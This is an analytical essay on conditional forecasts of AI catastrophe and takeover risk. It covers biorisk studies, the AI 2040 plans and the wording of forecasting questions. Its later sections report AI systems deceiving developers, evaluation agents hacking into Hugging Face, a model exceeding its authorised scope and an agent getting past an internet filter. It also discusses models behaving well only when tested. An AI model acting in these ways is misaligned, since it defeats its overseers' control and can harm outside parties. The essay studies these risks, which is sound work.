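In a like-for-like comparison, the risk rises from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.25% with the AI capability, then falls to 0.4% when safeguards are added. The capability therefore roughly quadruples the risk, and the safeguards remove about nine tenths of the increase. In the 10% scenario, the two sets of safeguards together also bring the risk close to the baseline. The study is often summarised as 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4%, as in its abstract, but the 1.5% and 0.4% come from different scenarios.

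FRI says only that the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'. In the studies of extinction, by contrast, the two groups' medians differed by a factor of eight or more. Perhaps the groups agree more easily about a familiar kind of disaster a few years away, but the choice of experts may also matter, since these were biologists and biosecurity specialists, not people who worry about AI takeover.

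The 0.3% is not the risk in a world without dangerous AI. It is an overall forecast, so it already includes some chance that the capabilities arrive and some chance that governments adopt the safeguards. A consistent forecaster who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the VCT result can put the chance of that result at no more than 20%. If she puts it at 10%, her forecast without it is

(0.3% − 0.10 × 1.5%) / 0.90 ≈ 0.17%

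### What the design gains, and which combination is missing

This study is about a specific threat in the near future, whereas the extinction studies were mostly about 2100 and left people to imagine how AI might kill everyone. Its institutional condition is also something a government could enact, while most of the institutional questions in McCaslin and colleagues' survey were about society getting worse.

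Respondents are also less likely to see a new law as a sign of danger when the capability is fixed first, because they have already assumed that half of non-experts can make influenza virus. They might still credit the safeguards with some benefits that actually come from a generally competent government.

The shorter horizon does little to help anyone check the forecasts of the outcome. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will be only slight evidence for a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5%, since the first gave that result a 99.7% chance and the second gave it 98.5%.

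FRI's summary also gives no forecast for safeguards without the AI capability, which makes it hard to tell how the two conditions interact. Safeguards might lower the risk even without that capability, since screening DNA orders might stop a trained biologist who never needed AI's help. The published medians are consistent with safeguards cutting the 0.3% baseline to 0.1%, in which case they would reduce the risk to about a third with or without the AI capability. The medians are also consistent with safeguards leaving the baseline at 0.3% and reducing the risk only once AI has the capability.

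The 0.4% figure applies only if governments adopt the safeguards, and it doesn't account for how likely that is. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, DNA screening in the US was largely voluntary for decades. The Biden administration then made federal funding depend on buying from companies that screen, and a Trump administration executive order emphasised enforcement and wider coverage. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* says adoption is still limited, partly because of cost.

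The technical condition concerns misuse, not alignment. An AI that is well aligned with its user's wishes could still make this risk worse, because an attacker would want a system that reliably does what they ask. The study therefore can't show how much strong governance would help if alignment turned out to be hard, or how people would respond to an AI that had escaped control.

### A similar estimate, built up from steps

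Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) examines a narrower question, the risk of epidemics started by one person or a very small group, and breaks it into parts much as Carlsmith did for AI takeover. The model multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the shares who could make a virus, would avoid being stopped, and would try in a given year, and then by the share of attacks that would turn into epidemics. A final parameter is the estimated number of deaths.

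His condition requires a randomised trial to find that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts to judge AI's help with attack plans satisfactory. He also assumes that nobody adds new safeguards.

| Annual chance of a lone-wolf epidemic | Baseline | Given the AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 0.15% | 1.0% |
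| His 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' median 90% range | 0.01% to 1% | 0.1% to 3.3% |

In Righetti's model, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have less training than the specialists, and he thinks they are much less likely to try.

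His results are similar to FRI's but not fully independent of them, because FRI helped run the survey of his reviewers (six experts and five superforecasters). The ranges are so wide that the top of his baseline range, 1.4%, is above his central estimate for a world with the AI capabilities. The uncertainty about the baseline is larger than the estimated increase of six or seven times.

### A condition that came true early

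Most respondents in FRI's survey expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. By April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, FRI and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched it. FRI thought AI had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

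TIME reported the study in July 2025 under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had said 1.5% if AI passed the test, and AI passed it. If that result were the only thing they had learned, they should now say 1.5%.

A conditional forecast includes guesses about what else will be true if the condition holds. An expert who thought AI would match virologists only in the 2030s may have pictured a system that could also coach a beginner through the physical work. If AI passes a written test much earlier than she expected, she has to ask whether the test measures what she thought it did.

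A hypothetical forecaster starts with the experts' estimate of 1.5%. She thinks that if AI passes the test, there is a 60% chance it can also coach beginners in the lab. She puts the annual risk at 2.3% if it can and leaves it at 0.3% if it can't.

0.60 × 2.3% + 0.40 × 0.3% = 1.5%

AI then passes, but other evidence makes her lower the chance that it can coach beginners from 60% to 15%.

0.15 × 2.3% + 0.85 × 0.3% = 0.6%

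She has been consistent throughout, yet her forecast is now 0.6% even though the condition has come true. The surprise could also raise her forecast above 1.5%, because if AI reached this level years earlier than she expected, it may be far more capable by 2028 than she had assumed.

FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their views had changed as they predicted. The closest to this so far is a separate survey about a laboratory trial that tested the kind of coaching my invented forecaster was unsure about.

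### How forecasters reacted to a laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in mid-2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions for three core tasks in reconstructing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several LLMs, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. About four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed all three tasks. With so few successes, the results can't rule out a modest benefit from LLMs, but they show no sign of a large one.

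In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The median respondent expected 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the other group to succeed. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 16% and 8%, and virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%, though the differences between the forecaster groups were not statistically significant. Respondents overestimated how much AI would help with lab work, whereas those in FRI's earlier study had underestimated how soon it would pass a written test.

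Respondents also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the experts' baseline in the earlier study, even though AI had by then passed the virology test. This is weak evidence that people update less than their conditional forecasts imply. The two samples differed, some respondents may not have known about the test result, and the safeguards that AI companies had begun adding may have reassured others.

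Estimates varied widely around the median. A quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, so estimates within the middle half of the group differed by a factor of up to 200.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed considerably. Seeing the other forecasts, rather than the trial's results, may have caused some of that narrowing.

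Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how they would estimate the risk if a 2026 repeat of the trial, with newer models, found a larger effect. If 25% of the LLM group and only 5% of the other group succeeded, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the earlier experts gave for AI enabling half of non-experts to make influenza virus, which is a harder task.

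These forecasts count accidental leaks from laboratories as well as deliberate attacks. If half of the 0.3% came from leaks that AI wouldn't affect, a rise to 0.7% would mean that the risk of an attack had nearly quadrupled, from 0.15% to 0.55%, while the total risk had slightly more than doubled.

After learning the 2025 results, the respondents expected success rates well below 25%. Their median forecast for the LLM group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for a repeat in 2030.

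## Risk estimates conditional on policy and political will

FRI's biological-risk study examined how two specific safeguards would affect one threat. Few people have estimated how much policy would change the risk from AI as a whole. One estimate came from a small workshop, and most of the others are individual opinions.

### The Metaculus and Future of Life Institute workshop

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop on which policies would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI. The institute, a non-profit, had just called for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work. The roughly 20 participants were professional forecasters from Metaculus and specialists in AI or AI policy.

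The organisers first wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how suddenly AI became powerful and how far companies and countries cooperated. In one, society has halted AI development at roughly the level of GPT-5 and enforces the limit. In another, an international body controls the only superintelligence. In the third, people hand more and more decisions to competing AI systems until life gets worse and hardly anyone understands why. In the last, a company secretly lets a system improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

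The specialists named developments that would push the world towards each story and ranked them. The organisers worked with them to match the top 20 or so with possible policies, and wrote forecasting questions about these. On average only five or six people answered each question. These are some of the median forecasts of what governments and companies would do:

| Action | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|
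| Limits on the computing power used for AI | 2027 | 15% |
| Mandatory reporting of large training runs | 2026 | 15% |
| Compulsory firmware that tracks how chips are used | 2028 | 7% |
| API restrictions to prevent self-improvement | 2027 | 7% |
| API restrictions and a ban on openly releasing powerful models | 2027 | 5% |
| US–China treaty on transparency about large training runs | 2030 | 16% |
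| Three of the largest AI companies jointly promise restraint | Before 2027 | 50% |

An API is the interface through which other software uses a model. By early 2023, programmers had begun to build "wrappers", programs that call a language model repeatedly so that it can pursue a goal on its own. Participants worried that such a system might use the model to keep rewriting its own wrapper. They gave this a 90% chance without API restrictions and a 67% chance with them. They put the chance at 60% if the US both restricted APIs and banned the open release of powerful models, and at 90% if it adopted only one of these policies or neither.

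The workshop's summary picks out API restrictions as especially promising, but the numbers suggest that they would do little alone. API restrictions had a 7% chance and both policies together had a 5% chance, so the ban would accompany the restrictions in five cases out of seven. If the risk is 60% in those five cases and 67% across all seven, it must be about 85% in the other two:

(5 × 60% + 2 × 84.5%) / 7 = 67%

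On this reading, API restrictions alone lower the chance of self-improvement only from 90% to about 85%. The calculation combines separate medians from very small groups, so it is weak evidence of what anyone believed, but it shows how easily forecasters can attribute to one policy the effect of another that tends to come with it.

The participants also thought limits on computing power would increase the number of leading developers, partly because the top companies could no longer pull ahead by buying more chips. They gave a 68% chance of more than ten leading developers in 2030 with such limits and a 51% chance without them. They still expected the limits to do more good by slowing progress than harm by intensifying competition.

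None of the published comparisons was about catastrophe. Participants put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 2%, but the workshop's report doesn't give this forecast with and without each policy. Readers will learn little about the risk from the API numbers unless they think self-improving wrappers are a major danger.

### Ord's estimate for all risks together

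In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause this century at one in six. The estimate accounts for his expectation that humanity will recognise the danger and take significant steps against it. Under business as usual, he thought the risk would be about twice as high, or one in three. He also thought humanity could remove the risk if it responded much better than he expected.

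If one in six is his average over a good and a bad response, and the good response leaves almost no risk, then he must consider the two about equally likely. But one in six may instead be his estimate for a middling response. His doubling also applies to all risks together, including engineered pandemics, so it doesn't show how much a better response would reduce the risk from AI.

### The plans in AI 2040

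A much more detailed set of estimates accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. In *AI 2040*, a US president takes office in 2029, when AI is about to automate AI research, and must choose between lettered plans. The lettering is similar to that in an October 2025 post by Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which sorted responses to misalignment into plans by level of political will.

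Under Plan A, the US and China agree to slow down, inspect each other's data centres and make almost all AI research public. Under Plan B, the US sabotages China's projects and spends the time it gains on safety. Plan C+ relies on domestic regulation to slow American companies by at least two months. Plan C has no such regulation, but the leading company slows down by at least a month. Under Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety.

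*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises a supplement in which Lifland compares the plans. Each takeover risk in the table is one minus Lifland's estimated probability of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The next column gives the range of probabilities that five of the six co-authors assigned to each plan happening. The last column multiplies the risk by the midpoint of that range.

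| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Takeover risk | Chance of the plan | Contribution to total risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% | 2.5 |
| B: sabotage | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% | 5.8 |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% | 9.1 |
| C: leading company slows down | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% | 9.0 |
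| D: race | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% | 28.1 |

The contributions add up to about 54 percentage points. The midpoints add up to only 89.5%, and the remaining 10.5% covers other outcomes such as an indefinite halt, so the total risk would be between 54% and 65%. No author has given this total, which combines one person's risk estimates with the midpoints of five people's odds. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

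Plan D accounts for about half of the 54 points, and Plans C and D together, under which the government does little, account for about two thirds. Plan A accounts for less than a twentieth because it is the safest of the five and one of the least likely. If campaigners moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the total would fall by 4.7 points. Moving ten points from Plan D to Plan C+ would lower it by only two, but might be much easier.

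Alignment is equally difficult under every plan, but the plans differ in how much time and effort people can spend on it. Lifland assigns 200 researcher-years of safety work to Plan D and a million to Plan A, which also has 200,000 times as much computing power for safety as Plan D. The estimated risk of takeover under Plan A is still 28%.

### Same politics, different risks

The co-authors agree much more about which plan is likely than about how dangerous it would be.

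| Author | Chance of Plan D | Takeover risk under Plan C | Takeover risk under Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Larsen | 50% | 70% | – |
| Dean | 30% | 50% | – |
| Lifland | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Halstead | – | 33% | – |
| Greenblatt | 28% | 20% | 45% |

(The assumptions behind these numbers vary a little. Lifland's risk under Plan C is 50% here and 60% in his own comparison.)

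Kokotajlo and Greenblatt give almost the same odds of a race, but the race contributes 27 percentage points to Kokotajlo's overall risk and about 13 to Greenblatt's. They must therefore disagree about what would happen during it, for instance how hard alignment is or how well companies could control systems they don't fully trust. Under Plan A, individual estimates of takeover risk range only from 19% to 30%. So a pessimist like Kokotajlo expects a strong agreement to reduce risk by much more than Greenblatt does.

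The people who made these estimates wrote Plan A together and recommend it, so their agreement about it is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. They also chose which plans to compare. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that it leaves out a US government takeover of the AI companies, which could be popular with voters. Plan B partly covers this, since it has the government merge the main American labs into one project under the president's control.

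An informal poll gives some idea of how likely Plan C is. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, about 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its research would be and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. They typically said it would be three months ahead and would give up a third of that lead, or one month, which is just enough to count as Plan C.

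The same team has given other estimates that are easy to confuse with these. Qubit reports that team members put the chance of misaligned AI causing literal human extinction, a narrower outcome than takeover, at 10–30%. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, give a 5–20% chance of Plan A "or something like it", slightly higher than the 3–15% in the table. They also give a roughly 15% chance of "total catastrophe" even if it happens.

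### When political will runs out

A plan's risk depends on whether people start it and how long they stick to it. Under Plan A, governments pause improvements in AI software around 2030 but let companies keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, AI systems could improve themselves far faster than they could have without it. Governments that lost the will to continue in 2035 might therefore leave the world in more danger than if they had never started.

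*AI 2040* proposes placing American data centres within China's reach and Chinese ones within America's, so that each country could destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down. Lifland's 28% is conditional on somebody attempting the plan, so it should already include some chance of failure. A forecast that assumed the agreement held until 2040 ought to be lower.

They don't recommend Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development, because of the same worry. They are sympathetic to it and think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade. Lifland's table gives no takeover risk for Plan S. Soares prefers a halt because he thinks people using AI to work on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, however much time they had. In a comment quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*,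 by the blogger thezvi, he says that attempting Plan A might still produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether. If he is right about alignment, extra years under Plan A would reduce the risk much less than Lifland's numbers imply.

### Would governments act only once the danger is obvious?

As in the earlier treaty example, strong political will may itself be a sign of danger. If so, the risk conditional on an agreement makes the agreement look less helpful than it is.

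Participants in the Metaculus workshop expected fear to drive policy. They gave limits on computing power in the US by 2025 a 30% chance if a moderate AI catastrophe came first and 10% otherwise. To count as moderate, a catastrophe only had to lead a senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. If such a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening, learning that the US had adopted the limits would raise that probability to 75%. But when participants compared self-improvement with and without a policy, the questions included no instruction to hold earlier catastrophes constant.

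Ord avoids the problem differently. He uses his revolver analogy to describe what humanity could achieve by trying harder, which is a claim about the effect of that effort.

*AI 2040* comes closest to separating a policy's effect from the effect of the circumstances that led to it. Its plans branch from the same point in 2029, so they share whatever has frightened people by then. thezvi says that AI has already dominated the 2028 election in this scenario because its importance has become obvious. Lifland's comparison can therefore be read as an estimate of how the choice of plan would change the risk in that world, although a president able to carry out Plan A might also be unusually competent.

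The odds of each plan depend on how frightened governments become. According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, Kokotajlo expects a moment when a US president panics about AI, and hopes that ideas like Plan A will already be familiar by then. If panic makes Plan A more likely and tends to come when AI is unusually dangerous, the risk in worlds where Plan A happens will be above Lifland's 28%, and multiplying 28% by the odds of Plan A will understate that plan's contribution to the total risk. The risk in those worlds could also be lower than 28%, since systems that misbehave openly may be easier to catch and correct.

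Events since July 2026 could have changed both sets of numbers. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that it might be better to start with domestic regulation and expand it into an international agreement, which would make Plan C+ a possible first step towards Plan A rather than an alternative to it. Hamamoto reports that on 30 September Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee there was about a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. Lifland's comparison assumes that governments or companies begin each plan in early 2029, so by Kokotajlo's estimate there is about a 50% chance that they would begin after AI research had been fully automated.

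## Turning "alignment is hard" and "governance is strong" into answerable questions

A forecaster can estimate the risk under Plan A without deciding exactly which agreements would count as Plan A, but checking later whether a condition held requires criteria. Small choices in those criteria can change what the forecast is about. McCaslin and colleagues make these choices unusually easy to see by printing each expert's suggestion, which they call a prompt, next to the finished question in their appendix.

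Criteria can fail in two ways. A question can resolve yes when the condition the expert had in mind does not hold (a false positive), or resolve no when it does (a false negative). The study's template asked question writers to look for examples of both.

### Six ways to measure a condition

The examples in the second column come from the appendix, some of them shortened. The false positives and false negatives are invented.

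| What settles the question | Example | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Over half of a panel strongly agree that alignment looks difficult | Whoever chose the panel was unusually worried, so its members are too | 60% of the panel agree and 40% strongly agree |
| Benchmark score | A large model does much worse than a small one on an alignment test | The developer gave only the small model safety training | The large model recognises the test and behaves well during it |
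| Incident | A leading lab reports that its AI behaved deceptively | The AI bluffed in a harmless game | The AI fooled everyone, so nobody reported it |
| Spending | Private AI investment passes $500 billion, as a sign of weak regulation | Investment booms under strict laws | A recession cuts investment while AI stays unregulated |
| Law in force | Any US government caps computing power | A county limits the size of data centres to save electricity | Congress requires a licence for every large training run but sets no cap |
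| Institution with stated members | A body that includes the US and China verifies AI standards | It checks only that companies label AI-made pictures | The two countries inspect each other's data centres without creating an organisation |

Plan A might well fall into the last cell, since it has the US and China inspect each other.

Panels are the most flexible of the six because their members can consider what a question was meant to measure. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, relies heavily on a "resolution council", a group that would give its best judgment when no other source could settle a question. But somebody has to choose the panel and keep it going. One question below could run until 2070, and it depends on people nominated by those who led Open Philanthropy in 2022.

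### Four attempts at "alignment is hard"

The question about "no aligned AGI" resolves yes unless a single system passes four tests by 2070. It must score at least 75% in each of 57 subjects on a question-answering benchmark and 90% on average. It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. A panel must find that it does well on the best alignment tests available. Finally, the median leading AI safety researcher must be at least 75% confident that the system is aligned and not just pretending to be, and fewer than 10% of these researchers may be less than 50% confident.

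Under the last rule, ten out of 100 researchers could keep the answer at "no aligned AGI" even if the other 90 were certain that the system was aligned. The capability tests create the opposite problem because they cover only exam questions and short programs. A well-behaved chatbot with no ability to plan or act could pass all four tests. The answer would then be "aligned AGI", even though nobody had shown how to align a system that could run a company or design a weapon.

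The experts' second-highest-scoring question is about high investment and hard alignment. Within three years of total world spending on computing for machine learning reaching $1 trillion, over half of the panel must strongly agree that alignment looks difficult and that most economically useful systems would be dangerous. The US Congress must also pay little attention, defined as mentioning "AI safety", "AI alignment" and closely related terms less than 80% as often as it mentioned Covid and pandemics in 2021.

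Hardly any subject comes up as often as Covid did in 2021. Congress could hold monthly hearings on AI safety and pass a strict law without reaching that level, so the second half of the question will probably be met almost whatever politicians do. Congress would also count as attentive if it constantly brought up AI safety only to mock it. Word counts also depend on which terms are in fashion. The Trump administration now prefers "superintelligence", or SI, to AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and somebody would have to decide whether "SI safety" is a closely related term. The criteria also leave out the competitive world the expert described, with more than a fifth of computing power outside the US and Europe.

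A third expert imagined that alignment fell far below its trend as models grew ten- or a hundredfold, and that two months of work failed to fix it. The finished question compares the largest publicly released model in 2030 with a similar model no more than a tenth of its size, and resolves yes if the larger model scores three standard deviations worse on an alignment benchmark.

The question omits the two months of failed repairs, which were the best measure of difficulty in the prompt. If engineers can reverse a large drop in a week, the problem is easy. A smaller drop that persists despite months of work would be more worrying, but the question would not count it.

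The fourth attempt would survey the safety team leads at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and ARC (the Alignment Research Center) in 2030 on how likely human extinction would be within 20 years if someone built human-level AI with the techniques available then. The question would resolve yes if their median answer was above 50%. The expert had suggested a threshold of 95%.

To answer, the team leads would have to think about governments and companies as well as alignment. A lead who finds alignment fairly easy but expects careless deployment might say 60%, while one who finds it very hard but expects governments to seize any dangerous system might say 10%. The survey is also very close to the ultimate question, so forecasters would mostly learn what a few other people forecast. *AI safety forecasting questions* raises this problem for a question about the extinction risk from ever larger training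 runs, because a council could resolve it but would not necessarily know more than the forecasters.

Another question in the set, meant to test whether alignment is difficult, has the same weakness. It can resolve yes if the heads of alignment organisations put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI above 10%.

### Three attempts at governance

The question about an international body is based on a scenario in which, after an AI disaster, the US, China and others work together on alignment and put people experienced in existential risk in charge. To meet the criteria, an intergovernmental organisation must promote and verify AI standards among its members, include the US and China, and have a budget of at least $20 million. A panel drawn from the leadership of alignment organisations must also agree that the body's leaders understand existential risk from AI well.

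This is one of the better institutional questions in the set, because anyone can check the membership and the budget, and neither depends on how hard alignment is. But the criteria set a low bar. Their comparison is the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, which had a budget of about $76 million in 2020. They don't specify how strict the standards must be or what happens to members who break them, and the panel judges what the leaders understand but not what powers they have. The deadline is also unclear, since the appendix lists the question under 2030 while the criteria run to 2050, and a body founded in 2049 might come too late to make much difference.

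The question on low cooperation between the US and China requires Chinese and American authors to account for less than 10% of international collaborations on AI papers in 2050. At least one of three other things must also be true:

- The US has agreements on powerful AI with other countries but none with China.
- Either country restricts exports of advanced chips to the other for more than ten years between 2030 and 2050.
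- US imports from China or exports to China fall by at least 30% from their 2022 level.

Suppose the United States and China sign a strict AI treaty in 2035 but keep their chip restrictions, and their scientists stop publishing together because the work has become secret. The question would resolve as low cooperation despite the treaty. If instead 12% of collaborations were Chinese-American, it would resolve no even if the governments were racing each other with no agreement.

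A third expert proposed "No progress on AI discourse/regulation by 2030" and suggested measuring it by the tone of *New York Times* coverage. Although the proposal mentions regulation, the finished criteria cover only investment and public opinion. Private AI investment must exceed $500 billion and be growing by at least $30 billion a year, and fewer than 70% of people in the median country of an international survey must say AI has mostly been bad for society.

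If governments passed good laws and AI became safer, fewer people would think AI was bad for society and companies might well keep investing in it, so the question would resolve as no progress. It would resolve as progress if the public were furious about AI, even if governments ignored them.

### How the response disappeared

Several experts described an AI disaster together with a poor response to it. The question writers mostly left out the response when they turned these prompts into criteria.

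| What the expert suggested | What the criteria do with the response |
|---|---|
| AI locks many people out of some important part of life, and the response is insufficient | Leave it out |
| Powerful AI wrecks institutions such as democracies, and people respond inadequately or don't care | Leave it out |
| Misaligned AI does costly damage, nobody has good ideas, and politicians show little interest | Require a second disaster at least two years later |
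| AI kills people, and the policy response is insufficient | Ask a panel whether the response worked |
| The world has not strengthened AI regulation enough | No criteria written |

The first row became the question on administrative disempowerment. The question would resolve yes if AI systems in a democracy wrongly threw out the votes of 5% of all voting-age citizens in a national election, even if the institutions did their job and the courts ordered a new election within weeks. Aldred's objection that a warning shot might frighten politicians into acting applies to this finished question but not to the expert's prompt, in which the response had already failed.

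The criteria for wrecked institutions don't require AI to have caused the damage. They require an AI system with high benchmark scores and at least $100 million in revenue, plus any one of five signs of social decline. One sign is a net two million people moving from democratic to autocratic rule, so a coup unrelated to AI in one small country would be enough.

The third row requires a disaster that kills at least 200 people or does $2 billion of damage by 2040, and another on that scale by 2050. A second disaster is some evidence that nobody solved the problem, but two unrelated accidents would also meet the condition. The condition would also miss cases where nobody did anything about the problem but luck prevented a second disaster.

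Only the regulation prompt is entirely about governments failing to regulate AI. Judging by the question codes, the same expert probably also proposed a scenario in which AI substantially runs the most profitable company on the New York Stock Exchange with no rules on its alignment. That prompt has no criteria either. McCaslin and colleagues say they ran out of time for one prompt about political responses but don't say which one.

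Their guidelines may explain why the other clauses were dropped. Question writers were supposed to remove elements that made a yes or a no too unlikely, and the interview guide says that removing conditions usually made questions simpler and more probable. Adding "and nobody responds well" makes any event less likely, so it is an obvious condition to cut. The report doesn't say whether the writers cut these particular clauses for that reason.

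Cutting such a clause can make a question less informative. Here is an invented forecaster for whom disasters matter only if the response fails.

| | Chance | Risk of extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster, and the response fails | 10% | 8% |
| Disaster, and the response works | 10% | 1% |
| No disaster | 80% | 1% |

She puts the overall risk at 1.7%. If a question asked whether a disaster will occur and the response will fail, a yes would raise her estimate to 8%, and the POM VOI (the share of her uncertainty she expects the answer to remove) would be about 9.1%. If it asked only whether a disaster will occur, a yes would raise her estimate to 4.5%, and the POM VOI would be about 5.4%. The simpler question is twice as likely to resolve yes, but she expects to learn less from it. Its answer would also make it look as if disasters themselves worried her, when she cares only about the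 response.

Only the question about a million deaths kept a condition about the world's response. It requires a panel to find, within two years of the deaths, that the response has reduced the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%. The wording doesn't specify whether this means 10% of the original chance or ten percentage points. On the second reading, a response that cut the chance from 8% to zero would count as ineffectual, because the reduction is only eight percentage points. A treaty that took five years to come into force could also count as a failure. Adding a few words to the condition could fix these faults.

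### Has a leading lab reported deception?

The question on deceptive behaviour by 2030 resolves yes if any of three things happens. First, an unintended action by a top lab's AI leads the company, a government or a regulator to investigate and find that the AI may have deceived its developers or deployers. Second, an AI's unintended action does at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel concludes that the AI hid its plans. Third, a top lab publicly reports that a state-of-the-art system it created behaved deceptively.

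On a plain reading, the third has already happened. OpenAI's August 2025 announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, reported deception in 4.8% of responses from its earlier o3 model and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses. The criteria don't require the deception to be serious or to harm anyone.

Yet the question's title calls the event a "warning shot", and the study's summary of it begins with a costly incident. A superforecaster who expected a yes to make her much more worried may have been imagining that incident. She could reasonably refuse to update on a percentage in a product announcement, but then her forecast was not really conditional on the written criteria.

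### Has a developer tried to disable a power-seeking AI?

For the question on power-seeking to resolve yes, a developer must try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million after it has shown one of several behaviours, such as hacking without human direction or getting around developers' attempts to restrict it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. This fits the hacking clause fairly well. The agents' assignment included hacking, but not breaking into Hugging Face. Cost is also unlikely to be an obstacle, since the question cites an estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 game-playing program.

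It is less clear that OpenAI tried to disable the system. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it moved to contain the agents. Stopping them might be enough if "AI system" means the group of running agents, but if it means the underlying model, containing some copies leaves the system intact. The second reading fits the cost threshold better, because companies pay millions to develop a model and very little to start another copy. On that reading, the incident does not meet the criteria.

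The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a weaker case. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped plans for a public release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Cancelling a release is not an attempt to disable the model, because the company can still use it internally. The model's behaviour would also have to include something on the list, such as getting around a restriction.

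A stronger candidate came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. Getting past the filter is plainly on the list, but it is unclear from the criteria whether temporarily pausing a system or taking away its tools counts as disabling it. Two careful judges could disagree about whether this incident qualifies, and more than 20 years remain before the deadline.

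The criteria also require only that the attempt come "after" the behaviour, not because of it. If a model hacked something in a test and the company switched it off years later to save money, the question could resolve yes.

### Does the US–China dialogue count as an international body?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Both governments described the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was due to meet by November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times.

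The dialogue meets only the membership requirement. Neither government has described an organisation with its own budget, standards or way to verify compliance, and there are no leaders for a panel to assess. Sharing test methods could be a first step towards common standards, so the question may still resolve yes by 2050. If the incident channel stopped a misunderstanding from turning into a war, that would not count towards the criteria.

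### What a usable pair would need

To compare a world where alignment is hard with one where governance is strong, forecasters need a separate question about each condition. Neither question should include the outcome or anyone's forecast of it. The survey of safety leads does not meet this requirement.

The two questions must also be worded so that an answer to one doesn't settle part of the other. The power-seeking question resolves yes only if an AI seeks power and its developer then acts against it, so it tests governance as well as technology. A no could mean that AI systems are safe or that companies leave dangerous ones running. Similarly, reports of deception depend on labs being honest enough to publish them.

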